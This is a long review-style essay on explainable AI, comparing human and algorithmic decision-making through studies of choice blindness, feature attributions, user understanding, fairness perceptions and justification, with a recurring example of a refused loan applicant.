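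Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly switched people's choices to test how they explain them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one of these "choice blindness" experiments. Participants saw two photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then swapped the pictures by sleight of hand, showed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The philosopher Cameron Buckner concludes that people have to infer the causes of their decisions from outside, much as LIME does with a model.

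Critics have questioned how much the older evidence proves. John Adair and Barry Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that cues about what the experimenters expected could have distorted their own data. Other critics reanalysed one of Nisbett's later experiments and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes. When people report their thinking also seems to matter. Some psychologists defend the reports people give when they think aloud during a task, but people who report afterwards forget and invent a good deal.

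*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on conceptual grounds that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might not know that the stockings' position influenced her but still report correctly that she compared how they felt. This supports some of what people say about themselves, though it may not help our applicant. If a loan officer disliked her accent and therefore looked harder at her debts, he could describe his thoughts about the debts accurately and still leave out the influence of her accent, which is what she most needs to know.

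The experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons. They don't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose influences that participants were unlikely to notice, as researchers do when they plant hints for language models. People may also have few reasons for picking one face over another, while a loan officer who checks an application against a written policy has at least one reason written down.

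### An illusion of understanding

People may also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter watching video interviews or a radiologist examining scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the decision process, either before or after trying to explain it in detail.

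| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Psychologists had already found that people feel they understand things like mechanical devices until they try to explain them. Here, trying to explain the decisions lowered people's ratings of their own understanding for both kinds of decision-maker, but much more for the humans. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same, but are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm.

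They tested this by changing how well participants thought they could do the judge's job. They told half of a new group of 400 that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending and do it well, and told the other half that people find it hard and do it badly. Explaining the judge's process lowered the average rating by 1.38 points among those told it was easy, compared with 0.48 among those told it was hard. The drop for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two groups. In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. This reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36, again without significantly changing the drop for the algorithm.

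These results fit the projection account well, but they measure how much people feel they understand, not whether they could predict what a judge would do. Projection might help with prediction, since someone who would worry about an applicant's debts can reasonably guess that a loan officer would too. The participants also knew nothing about how the judge or algorithm worked, so the experiments don't show how people respond when a bank gives reasons.

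Bonezzi and colleagues say that strict transparency rules for accurate algorithms may be impractical and harmful. Their findings help explain why people might want such rules. But a rule can be justified even if people support it because of an illusion, so the findings don't settle whether algorithms should face a higher standard.

### Why ask more of an algorithm?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard on grounds that don't depend on overrating people. Their main argument goes like this:

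1. Decisions that seriously affect people should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost.
2. For some decisions, an adequate explanation has to describe the decider's design.
3. It is often feasible to describe and change the design of an algorithm, but much less so with a human brain.
4. So people should, by default, demand more transparency from algorithms.

Zerilli and colleagues accept something close to the first premise. To support the second, Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A control system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle, the system pushed the nose down. One could explain this in terms of beliefs and goals by saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation would fit many different designs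 equally well, and an engineer couldn't learn from it that a single faulty sensor should never have been able to cause a crash.

Design can help explain people's behavior too. If someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities involuntarily, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people. But neuroscientists can seldom trace an ordinary decision to the brain's wiring, and employers can't change that wiring. Developers can change an algorithm, which also makes them more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote that people's right to privacy, which machines don't have, may be another reason to treat people and algorithms differently.

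Their other argument is that some algorithms have no explanation at the level of beliefs and reasons. They imagine an image classifier that looks for dogs and relies on a combination of pixel values such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can translate an image classifier's computation into a belief about legs or fur. The classifier might have labelled a picture a dog if one pixel had been blue, but knowing that doesn't help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. Dennett allowed explanations in terms of beliefs only where they reliably predict behaviour, so they fail his test here. A simpler model that approximates the classifier might not be faithful to it.

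This second argument is less convincing for loans, because people know what income and debt mean even if they can't follow how a model combines them. An applicant may also get little use from a description of a network's design, such as how many layers it has and what its developers trained it to predict. The first argument is more convincing. A bank can run the same application through its model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, and can keep an exact copy of last year's model for an auditor. It can't do either with a loan officer, who would remember the first version of the file. So algorithms have a potential for transparency that people lack, though developers may still be unable to turn it into an explanation our applicant can follow.

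Günther and Kasirzadeh call the higher standard a default, which good reasons can override. The standard might no longer be reasonable if it prevented a hospital from using an opaque system that saved many more patients. Their position is therefore closer to that of Zerilli and colleagues than it first appears, and both would have to consider the downsides of transparency in each case.

### Reasons as commitments

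Peters accepts that people often get the causes of their decisions wrong, but he denies that this makes them as opaque as algorithms. When people give a reason for a decision, they also commit themselves to acting consistently with it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of work experience. She knows her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she then hires someone equally inexperienced, so she tends to bring her later decisions into line with the reason she gave. Philosophers call this "mindshaping". Even if the reason was false of the first decision, it can become true of later ones.

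Some follow-up studies of choice blindness support him. When participants chose again between the same two faces, those who had defended the face they originally rejected now chose it. In a 2018 experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their answer. Many accepted the false answer as their own and defended it. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

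A separate explanation program has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a second program that wrongly cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who cited age could make age count in later cases. Peters adds that a professional's intuitions may have begun as explicit rules, learned in training and practised until they became automatic, so even a hunch can have reasons behind it. He concedes that training can instil prejudices in the same way.

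He concludes only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent. He knew of no study that had compared how well people's explanations and AI explanations predict later decisions. His evidence that people mostly keep to their stated reasons is that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This evidence is weak, because an applicant who sees only her own refusal can't tell whether the bank treated the next person differently. And if the loan officer refused her because of her accent but said it was her debts, his strictness about debts from then on wouldn't correct her refusal. Self-regulation would make his stated reason a better predictor of his later decisions, but she still wouldn't know why he had refused her.

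The duty to give reasons can also influence a decision before it is made. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, find that the law uses reason-giving largely to restrain human judgment. An official who expects to defend a refusal in writing will probably take more care over it and may drop a ground that would look bad. A predictive model produces the same output whether or not another program will explain it later, and it has no reputation to protect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that a duty to explain might influence the people around the model, but suspect the effect is weaker. It could still be considerable, since a bank that has to explain every refusal has a reason to buy a model it can explain.

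### Can a language model keep to its reasons?

Peters's comparison assumes that one system makes the decision and a separate system, which cannot alter the first, explains it. LIME and SHAP fit this description, but a language model can generate its reasons first and then produce the decision with those reasons as part of its input.

Suppose the fourth bank's model approves our applicant with the stated reason that a debt someone else will pay should not count. If the next application arrives in the same conversation, that reason is still in the model's input and can influence its recommendation. In a new conversation the reason is gone, whereas a loan officer would remember what he had said and a colleague could remind him. The bank could make up for this by storing each reason and adding the relevant ones to later applications, as a court follows its earlier rulings.

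Developers can also use training to produce an effect close to the one Peters describes. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles, its behaviour improved too, although this came from the training rather than a wish to seem consistent.

Even so, a decision-maker may give a reason for one decision and not follow it in the next. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, judged the same debt ratio differently when a sentence about religion changed. A recruiter who did this would face the criticism that Peters expects. But the model handled the two applications separately, so the result doesn't show what it would have done if it had seen its first reason when making the second decision.

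A bank could test whether a model's stated reason affects its later decisions. It could have the model decide a case and state its reason, then give it new cases in which that reason favors one decision and a known bias, such as a preference for formal letters, favors the other. The model would decide each new case once with the earlier reason in its instructions and once without. If the reason made the model's decisions more consistent, it would be having some of the effect that Peters thinks only people's reasons can have. The bank would also have to check that the reasons were specific, because a model could easily keep to a reason as vague as "overall financial position".

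So Peters's objection applies to separate explanation programs but not to all AI systems. For language models, researchers would have to measure the size of the effect. The regulation would also come from outside the model, since the bank would choose which reasons to store and have to notice when the model's decisions departed from them. Peters sets aside such mixed systems of people and algorithms, but a bank would most likely use one.

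### How high to set the bar

A bank deciding whether to replace its loan officers with a model should compare the model with those officers as they actually are, including the snap judgments they don't know they make. If the bank insists that the model explain itself perfectly, applicants could be left with officers who decide worse but sound more reasonable. The bank could also remove this double standard by asking more of its officers. It could make them record their reasons before they announce a decision, and check whether applicants with similar finances got similar answers.

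The bank cannot learn from these comparisons whether its model can meet whichever standard it chooses. A loan officer's mistakes about his own motives do not make LIME's formula more faithful to an opaque model. The opacity of human reasoning also makes it harder to build a system that reasons as people do. If the officer's account of his reasoning is partly a theory about himself, a system built from that account will reproduce the theory, and someone would still have to find out how he decides.

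## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The third bank could print Shapley shares beside every score its loan officers see. It might hope this helps them understand the model, meaning they can predict what it would decide, or makes them trust it more. It might want appropriate reliance, where officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Or it might care only whether they make better decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

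Take an officer who handles 100 applications, of which the model gets 80 right. The figures are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 20 errors: how many she overrules | 8 | 1 |
| Model's 80 correct decisions: how many she overrules | 12 | 3 |
| **Her correct decisions** | **76** | **78** |

With explanations, the decision-maker gets slightly more decisions right, but she accepts 19 of the model's errors, compared with 12 without explanations. She also overrules the model less often, which can look like trust even though she is catching fewer of its errors. If she had always followed the model, she would have got 80 decisions right.

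Tests with real users seem rare. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Siu and colleagues that researchers have evaluated human understanding for under 1 percent of explanation methods. Even if the true share were ten times higher, most methods would reach users without such a test.

### Predicting what the system will do

One way to test understanding is to show people a case and ask what the system will decide. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used this task in *CoAX* to study how people reason from explanations. They criticize earlier researchers for mostly guessing at why explanations failed. One failure they cite comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

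The cases concerned wine quality, forest types and people's incomes, and each had five features. Some participants saw a full feature attribution, with bars for and against the model's decision. Others saw only the bars in favour, and a third group saw no explanation.

Twenty students first thought aloud as they worked. Without an explanation, they picked out a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. Everyone who saw the full attribution added up the bars, at least roughly. The students who saw only the bars in favour used several methods, some of them mistaken. One student predicted one type of wine whenever "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. Another stopped using the bars because they had led to wrong answers.

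In the online study that followed, 335 people practised on ten cases in each of two sessions and then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. Those who could still see the full attribution did significantly better than those who had never seen an explanation. This result is less impressive because the bars for a case add up, at least approximately, to the model's output, so anyone who can add them already has most of the answer.

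The researchers then took the explanations away, which was a more informative test. People who had practised with explanations still generally did better than those who had not, although the differences were not significant on every dataset. They had apparently learned something about the model. But only 32 to 65 percent of those who had practised with the full attribution kept weighing the features against each other from memory. The others went back to looking at a few favourite features.

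Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred these strategies by writing a small program for each one and checking which program best matched a person's answers. A match shows only that the person answered as if using that strategy, and the matches were not always close. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, two ordinary machine learning models fitted the answers of people shown full attributions better than the strategy programs did. The researchers also excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the results may overstate how well explanations work when everyone receives them.

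### Reading too much into an explanation

A loan applicant can read every number in an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a customer who had asked for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three explanations in turn: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the customer's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

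The interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the customer could do to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions, but the participants rarely noticed. When shown the attribution, four assumed that a feature that had lowered the score needed to increase, which is the kind of inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most to the original decision. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of a feature's importance.

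That last mistake is easy to make with our applicant. Her approval probability might climb steeply as her income rises above $40,000, but the slope describes how the probability would change if her income changed, not how much her present income contributed to the refusal.

Showing participants all three explanations together did not reliably correct their misunderstandings, even though the answers to all four questions were now on the screen. They tended to choose a favourite explanation and either ignore the others or treat them as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One participant read about feature attributions and still believed that the counterfactual explanation had identified the important features.

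Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to hear why their inference fails. They built a second chatbot that first points out what people cannot conclude from the current explanation, then supplies an explanation that does support the conclusion. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. Participants then answered ten questions about new customers without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants answered those six correctly.

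| | Explanation only | Chatbot that points out limits | Chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Repeatedly telling people what they can't infer may teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often, but that wouldn't explain why users of the full chatbot also did better on the questions they could answer. They also spent longer on the task, about 16 minutes compared with 10, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample customers. A bank's applicants may not be willing to spend that much time or ask that many questions.

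Participants judged their own understanding poorly. Those who saw only the explanation misread it far more often than users of the full chatbot did, but they did not rate it significantly harder to understand. This resembles the illusion of understanding that people have about human decision-makers. A bank would therefore not discover the problem by asking customers whether its letters were clear.

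The questions people typed suggest that the problem is common. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions and found that in 77.5 percent of them, people asked for something the displayed explanation could not provide. Mansi and colleagues' advice to start from what people want to do with an explanation therefore seems sensible. But Xuan and colleagues measured whether people understood the explanation, and someone could understand it perfectly and still make a bad decision.

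### When the explanation contradicts the user

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that did measure decisions. It took place at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors have to judge how likely each newly unemployed person is to remain out of work for a year or more. The researchers gave 156 counsellors a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors in three job centres saw only the rating and a risk score, while those in three others also saw six factors behind the prediction, chosen by SHAP. All could replace the model's rating with their own. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and in December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

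The model tended to associate a college education with higher risk. The counsellors apparently believed the opposite, since those who saw no explanations tended to lower graduates' risk ratings. So when SHAP listed a college education among the reasons for a high rating, it drew counsellors' attention to a point on which they disagreed with the model.

Wan and colleagues analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. Counsellors with explanations were right less often than counsellors without them, by about 3.5 percentage points when education was not among the listed factors and about 14 points when it was. Most of the additional loss in accuracy came from cases in which counsellors overruled the model. The researchers suggest that counsellors paid too much attention to the factor they disagreed with and too little to other relevant facts.

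The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers assigned explanations by job centre, and with only six centres, local differences in how counsellors treated graduates could account for part of the result. They also inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their decisions rather than asking them. Finally, the job seekers in the study were looking for work during the pandemic, when a belief about graduates that was accurate in ordinary years may have been wrong.

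Even so, the result is a problem for a common argument for explanations. Doctors caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because it contradicted what they knew. The counsellors also saw a factor that contradicted what they thought they knew, and on average they did worse. In both cases people could tell from the explanation that they disagreed with the model, but not who was right. Wan and colleagues accept that such conflicts could improve decisions where people know something the model doesn't, but say an organisation can't tell in advance whether they will help or harm.

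The employment service could stop listing education as a factor, which would avoid the conflict but make the explanation less faithful. Wan and colleagues would rather tell counsellors how the model was trained and why it might link education to unemployment. They also want counsellors to find out whether their assessments proved correct, which did not happen during the trial. This last proposal, which the experiment did not test, seems the most promising, because a counsellor who keeps wrongly overruling the model about graduates could learn to stop.

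### Would familiar reasoning help?

If explanations cause trouble when they contradict people, explanations closer to people's own reasoning might work better. Nobody has directly tested whether such explanations are easier to understand, so Keswani and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. They cite research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting aside their own perspective takes effort. They also cite a study in which experts struggled with explanations that did not match how people in their discipline reason.

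The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues (2024) is evidence only about trust. Dermatologists who gave the same reasons as the system probably also reached the same diagnosis, so they may have trusted it more because its explanations overlapped with their own or because it agreed with their diagnosis.

This kind of trust could also lead people to rely on a system when they shouldn't. If a doctor and a system look at the same features of a mole, those features may mislead both, and the familiar explanation would then reassure her when both are wrong. A system that reasons differently might catch what she misses. Keswani and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also cite work by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) on combinations of people and AI as evidence against it.

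A direct test would need two equally accurate systems, one that reasons much as dermatologists do and one that doesn't, each with a faithful explanation. Researchers could then compare how often doctors predicted each system's next diagnosis and how often they noticed its errors. Rewriting one system's explanation in more familiar terms would not be enough, since the new version might no longer describe what the system did.

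Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, drop the explanation and train software to present each case in whatever way helps people decide. If *x* is a case, *y* the right answer and *h* the way a person decides on seeing the software's advice, the software tries to minimise

Σ error(y, h(advice(x)))

The difficulty is that *h* is a human being, and nobody has a formula for her. The researchers get around this by repeating four steps:

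1. The software turns some cases into advice, such as pictures, and people decide on the basis of it.
2. A neural network learns to imitate those decisions.
3. The software adjusts its advice until the imitation decides more accurately.
4. People decide again with the new advice, which shows where the imitation was wrong.

In the first experiment, each case was a cloud of points that formed an X or an O when viewed from the right angle and looked like noise otherwise. The software began with an angle that was useful to a fully accurate neural network, but people could not make sense of the view. After five rounds of at most 20 questions each, people classified every cloud correctly without ever seeing a prediction from the machine.

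This is a toy problem because everyone can recognise an X, whereas no picture of a loan application makes the right answer obvious. The approach also optimises only the last of the four results, better decisions. A picture could lead a loan officer to the right answer without helping her understand anything, and a rejected applicant would still have no explanation.

An explanation's usefulness depends heavily on its purpose. Hilgard and colleagues trained software to highlight words that would help people judge whether film reviews were favourable, and compared it with LIME. LIME highlighted words such as "movie" that convey no opinion, which may help a developer debug a classifier but is little help to someone judging the review.

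### Does an explanation make a decision seem fair?

All these studies concern people who use a system or try to interpret it. Those on the receiving end also care whether it treated them justly. In 2018, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, showed British participants invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance or frozen their bank account. They compared four kinds of explanation:

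- a feature attribution;
- a counterfactual explanation;
- a similar past case, such as another driver who later had an accident;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or habits.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw a single kind of explanation, or none, for twelve cases. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In another experiment, however, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same person's applications, and they judged decisions less favourably when the explanation was a similar past case, especially compared with a counterfactual explanation.

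Most applicants get one letter from one bank, so the first experiment is probably closer to their situation. The second may better represent someone who applies to several lenders and compares their replies. People who said they understood how a decision was made also tended to call the process fair, but the correlation was modest (0.40).

Interviews with 19 other participants help explain the dislike of explanations that cite past cases. One objected that the applicant might perform well even though someone similar had performed badly. Others accepted a refusal more readily if it came with something the applicant could do about it. Some rejected judging a person by statistics about others at all, so no style of explanation would have satisfied them.

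The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, without a model, to study how people react to different kinds of information, whether or not it is faithful. A false explanation could therefore have scored just as well. Binns and colleagues recognise the danger that a style of explanation could make decisions seem more just by exploiting people's biases. A lender that chose its explanations by this measure alone might satisfy applicants while still using an unjust model.

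### Room to negotiate

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, asked in more open-ended terms what people want from a decision process. They held five three-hour workshops with 60 participants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The groups discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and police work. For each, they chose between systems, and the trade-off was mostly between accuracy and explanations, appeals or oversight.

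Participants wanted explanations so that they could find errors in their records, have grounds for an appeal or learn how to do better next time. Some considered being given an explanation a matter of respect. A Finnish participant thought that doctors might learn from a system that explained its diagnoses.

But participants did not want explanations everywhere. In stroke cases, many cared more about accuracy and speed, and one remarked that a good explanation is little comfort "if you're already in a casket". Nobody needed a parking fine explained if the photograph was clear. The need for an explanation depended on how serious the decision was, but also on whether the person could do anything with the information and would get another chance. Participants in Britain noticed that an employer might want accuracy where an applicant would want an explanation.

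Many participants also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. No explanation provides this. Unlike an appeal against a mistake, such a request may arise even when the data are accurate and the rule was applied correctly. One participant imagined telling an employer that he lacked some of the qualifications but would learn quickly, and offering to work for a month to prove it. Another described a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree.

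Our applicant's letter about her hospital bill is a request of this kind. The second bank can fully explain why it refused her by sending her its formula, and she can follow every step. But her figures and the arithmetic are correct, so she has nothing to dispute. She needs someone who is allowed to leave $10,000 out of the calculation.

Some participants even valued inconsistency. Two Americans had noticed that a credit card company might give different answers depending on who picked up the phone. German participants worried that if every employer used the same system, someone it rejected once would be rejected everywhere. A few people preferred a less accurate system because they thought its decisions would be easier to overturn.

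Negotiation also harms some people. One American spoke fondly of the Old West, where a bank manager might lend to a man because he knew his family. A man whose family the manager didn't know or didn't like would not have got the loan. Woodruff and colleagues accept that negotiation can bring back the bias and unfairness that automation was supposed to remove.

Participants in the workshops, held in late 2019, assumed that AI follows rigid criteria and cannot make exceptions. Language models have made part of that assumption outdated, but the bank still has to decide whether its model may make exceptions and which stories should count.

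## Could a justification take the place of an explanation?

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that organisations should stop promising to explain opaque systems and concentrate on what makes a good reason for a decision, such as which applicants' stories should count when a bank lends. They still favour readable models for critical decisions, but doubt that such models can cope with text, images or long medical records. Where an organisation uses an opaque system, they want people to justify the system's decisions, regardless of how it reached them.

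### What moved the decision and what supports it

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between motivating and normative reasons with the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood for the first time because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did, but it is a poor normative reason because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

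On one view, an explanation should give motivating reasons, which post hoc methods are meant to provide but cannot. A justification only has to give normative reasons, which people can find by moral argument without knowing how the system works.

The claim about post hoc methods is too broad. A counterfactual explanation may not reveal a motive, but it can accurately show an applicant what would change the output.

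The argument centers on two medical cases. In one, a neural network uses patients' records to predict when they will die. The hard question is whether doctors should tell a patient the prediction, given how the news might affect the rest of her life. Describing the network's calculations would not answer that question. In the other, an algorithm decides who receives donated organs, and what matters is whether anyone can defend the resulting distribution. Babic and colleagues conclude that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using either system ethically.

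The cases show that an explanation is not sufficient, but they are less convincing about whether it is necessary. Doctors caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, for example, only because they could read the model.

Babic and colleagues also argue that people can trust what they don't understand. Nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, but patients trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that review them. Babic and colleagues then imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is readable and otherwise fair, but reduces a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. But people could object to the sports-car rule only because they could read it. If the algorithm were opaque, a committee that looked for good reasons behind each allocation might never discover the rule.

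### The appeal court

An American appeal court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons in her written opinion. It does not try to find out whether something else influenced her, such as a tendency to believe the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues want people to review algorithmic decisions in the same way.

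They mention in a footnote that, as an exception, evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. This seems to concede a good deal, because a bribe matters even if the judgment is well argued, since it shows that something improper produced the result. An applicant who suspects that a bank marked her down for her ethnicity has the same kind of complaint, and she can't pursue it if nobody may ask what caused the decision.

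Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a Polish court that relies on an expert witness. The court can't simply say that the expert decided the case, and he argues that the bank shouldn't treat the score that way either. He wants the bank to set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He thinks model weights and formulas are of little use to most borrowers.

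Despite his title, Górski would keep explanations. He interprets the European right to an explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account. He also endorses guidelines under which a lender states what kinds of data it used and why they were relevant. His argument is legal, supported by earlier studies of how users struggle with technical explanations, and he did not test whether borrowers do better with justifications.

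### How people would justify a system

Babic and colleagues apply their proposal to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, people would compare how badly he and the other patients need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would add. They might also insist that race and religion never count, whatever the consequences.

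In an extreme version, the queue contains 50 white patients in their fifties in poor health and 50 black patients in their twenties in good health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom is black and comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find this hard to justify, but suggest that someone might defend it if the places had come from a random draw. (They think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.)

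That defence depends on how the algorithm produced the queue. If it drew the order at random, the chance of all 50 white patients coming first would be about 1 in 10²⁹, so nobody should accept the defence without looking at the mechanism. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to the process, the outcome or both. A justification that appeals to the process needs some of the information an explanation would provide.

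Their practical advice has a similar consequence. Suppose a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak. It should then do the following:

- It should check whether it really treated the sickest, and whether it measured sickness well.
- If it turns away black patients four times as often as white ones, it should find out why. White patients may have been sicker, which would leave the policy intact. But if the hospital's measure misses illness in black patients, the justification may fail.
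- If it switches to treating the poorest patients first, it should announce the change and defend it.

The second of these checks requires someone to investigate how the system assesses patients.

Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every algorithmic decision. They see no point in justifying each trade by a financial algorithm, but think a patient may have a right to a justification when scarce medical care is at stake. In cases between these, people could apply for a justification, as they apply for an appeal. They also want humans to provide the justifications, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principle to follow. Górski is more open to having language models draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep the drafts accurate, though he warns that such models can present false information as fact.

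### What a refused applicant needs

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model that rated teachers, and the city used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who were fired could not find anyone to explain why. One of their colleagues asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

In response to cases like this one, Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". This includes telling decision-makers what matters to them, adapting their own behaviour to the rules, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. The interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Such institutions can be opaque even without software. *Explanation and agency* (2022) similarly defends a general right to explanation for people significantly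 affected by choices they don't understand, whether or not a machine was involved.

Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers both causal explanations of what produced a decision and normative explanations of what justifies it. An applicant might need both for a single refusal.

Suppose a fifth bank uses an opaque model that considers income, debt, late payments and postcode, and lends to anyone whose approval probability is at least 0.50. Our applicant, who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, gets a probability of 0.40. A loan officer who sees only her income, her debts and the refusal writes to tell her that her debts are half her income, that 18 percent of past borrowers with debts this high defaulted, and that the bank loses money if more than 10 percent default. All of this is true, and a bank that refused everyone with such debts could use it to defend its policy.

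The bank also runs the model on altered versions of her application, with these invented results:

| Change to the application | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Remove three late payments | 0.55 |
| Change her postcode to one across the river | 0.52 |
| Leave out the $10,000 hospital bill | 0.57 |

She has never paid late. The bank has confused her with another customer of the same name, and correcting the record would get her the loan. The officer's letter would never have led her to the mistake, because it doesn't mention late payments. She also learns that she would have got the loan if she lived across the river. If the two sides of the river differ in ethnic make-up, she has grounds to ask for an investigation. The table also shows that the bank doesn't follow the rule in the letter, because it would lend to her with a corrected record even though her debts would still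 be half her income.

The table shows her that leaving out the hospital bill would reverse the decision, but not whether the bank *ought* to leave it out. The letter adds that high debts matter because people who have them often default. Her insurer will pay this bill next month, so she can argue that the bank's reason applies to only half of her debt.

The use of postcodes also needs a justification. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes a similar case in which a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of a long loan history counted against her. A long history might matter because it shows that someone uses credit responsibly, or only because it is more common among affluent people, which would be a less fair reason. Taylor doubts that an opaque system can provide this kind of reason. The fifth bank's software may have used postcodes only because they reduced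 its errors, so the bank would have to justify their use itself or stop using them.

### Can a good letter hide a bad decision?

Babic and colleagues accept that people can write false justifications, but reply that a decision-maker who must give a reason at least says something others can examine. The fifth bank's letter commits the bank to a rule about debts. An auditor who checked the bank's loans would find borrowers with equally high debts and could ask why the bank had treated them differently.

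Some philosophers go further and argue that justifications do more than transparency to make decisions fair and open to challenge. They point out that learned systems mostly rely on proxies, facts that tend to accompany what matters. A model might count years at an address because people who rarely move often have steady incomes. An applicant would learn from an explanation that her address history counted, while a justification would concern whether her income is steady.

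On this view, an applicant who challenges a refusal should win only if it fails the standards a lender ought to meet, however the system reached it. Fairness depends on whether the people who make the final decisions give sound reasons and apply them consistently. A regulator can check this by comparing the letters, and would have to compare many decisions even if the model were transparent. Defenders add that applicants can more easily meet sensible standards, such as having low debts, than satisfy a model's quirks, which may depend on traits they can't change, such as ethnicity.

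Those who favor justification could say that our applicant's late payments don't matter. If the bank refuses everyone with debts like hers, it has treated her fairly and the mistake made no difference. If it doesn't, her complaint is that the bank is inconsistent. This answer works well when a bank has a fixed rule and an officer who actually applies it. But the applicant has only her own letter, so she can't tell whether the bank is consistent and would have to wait for the regulator to find out.

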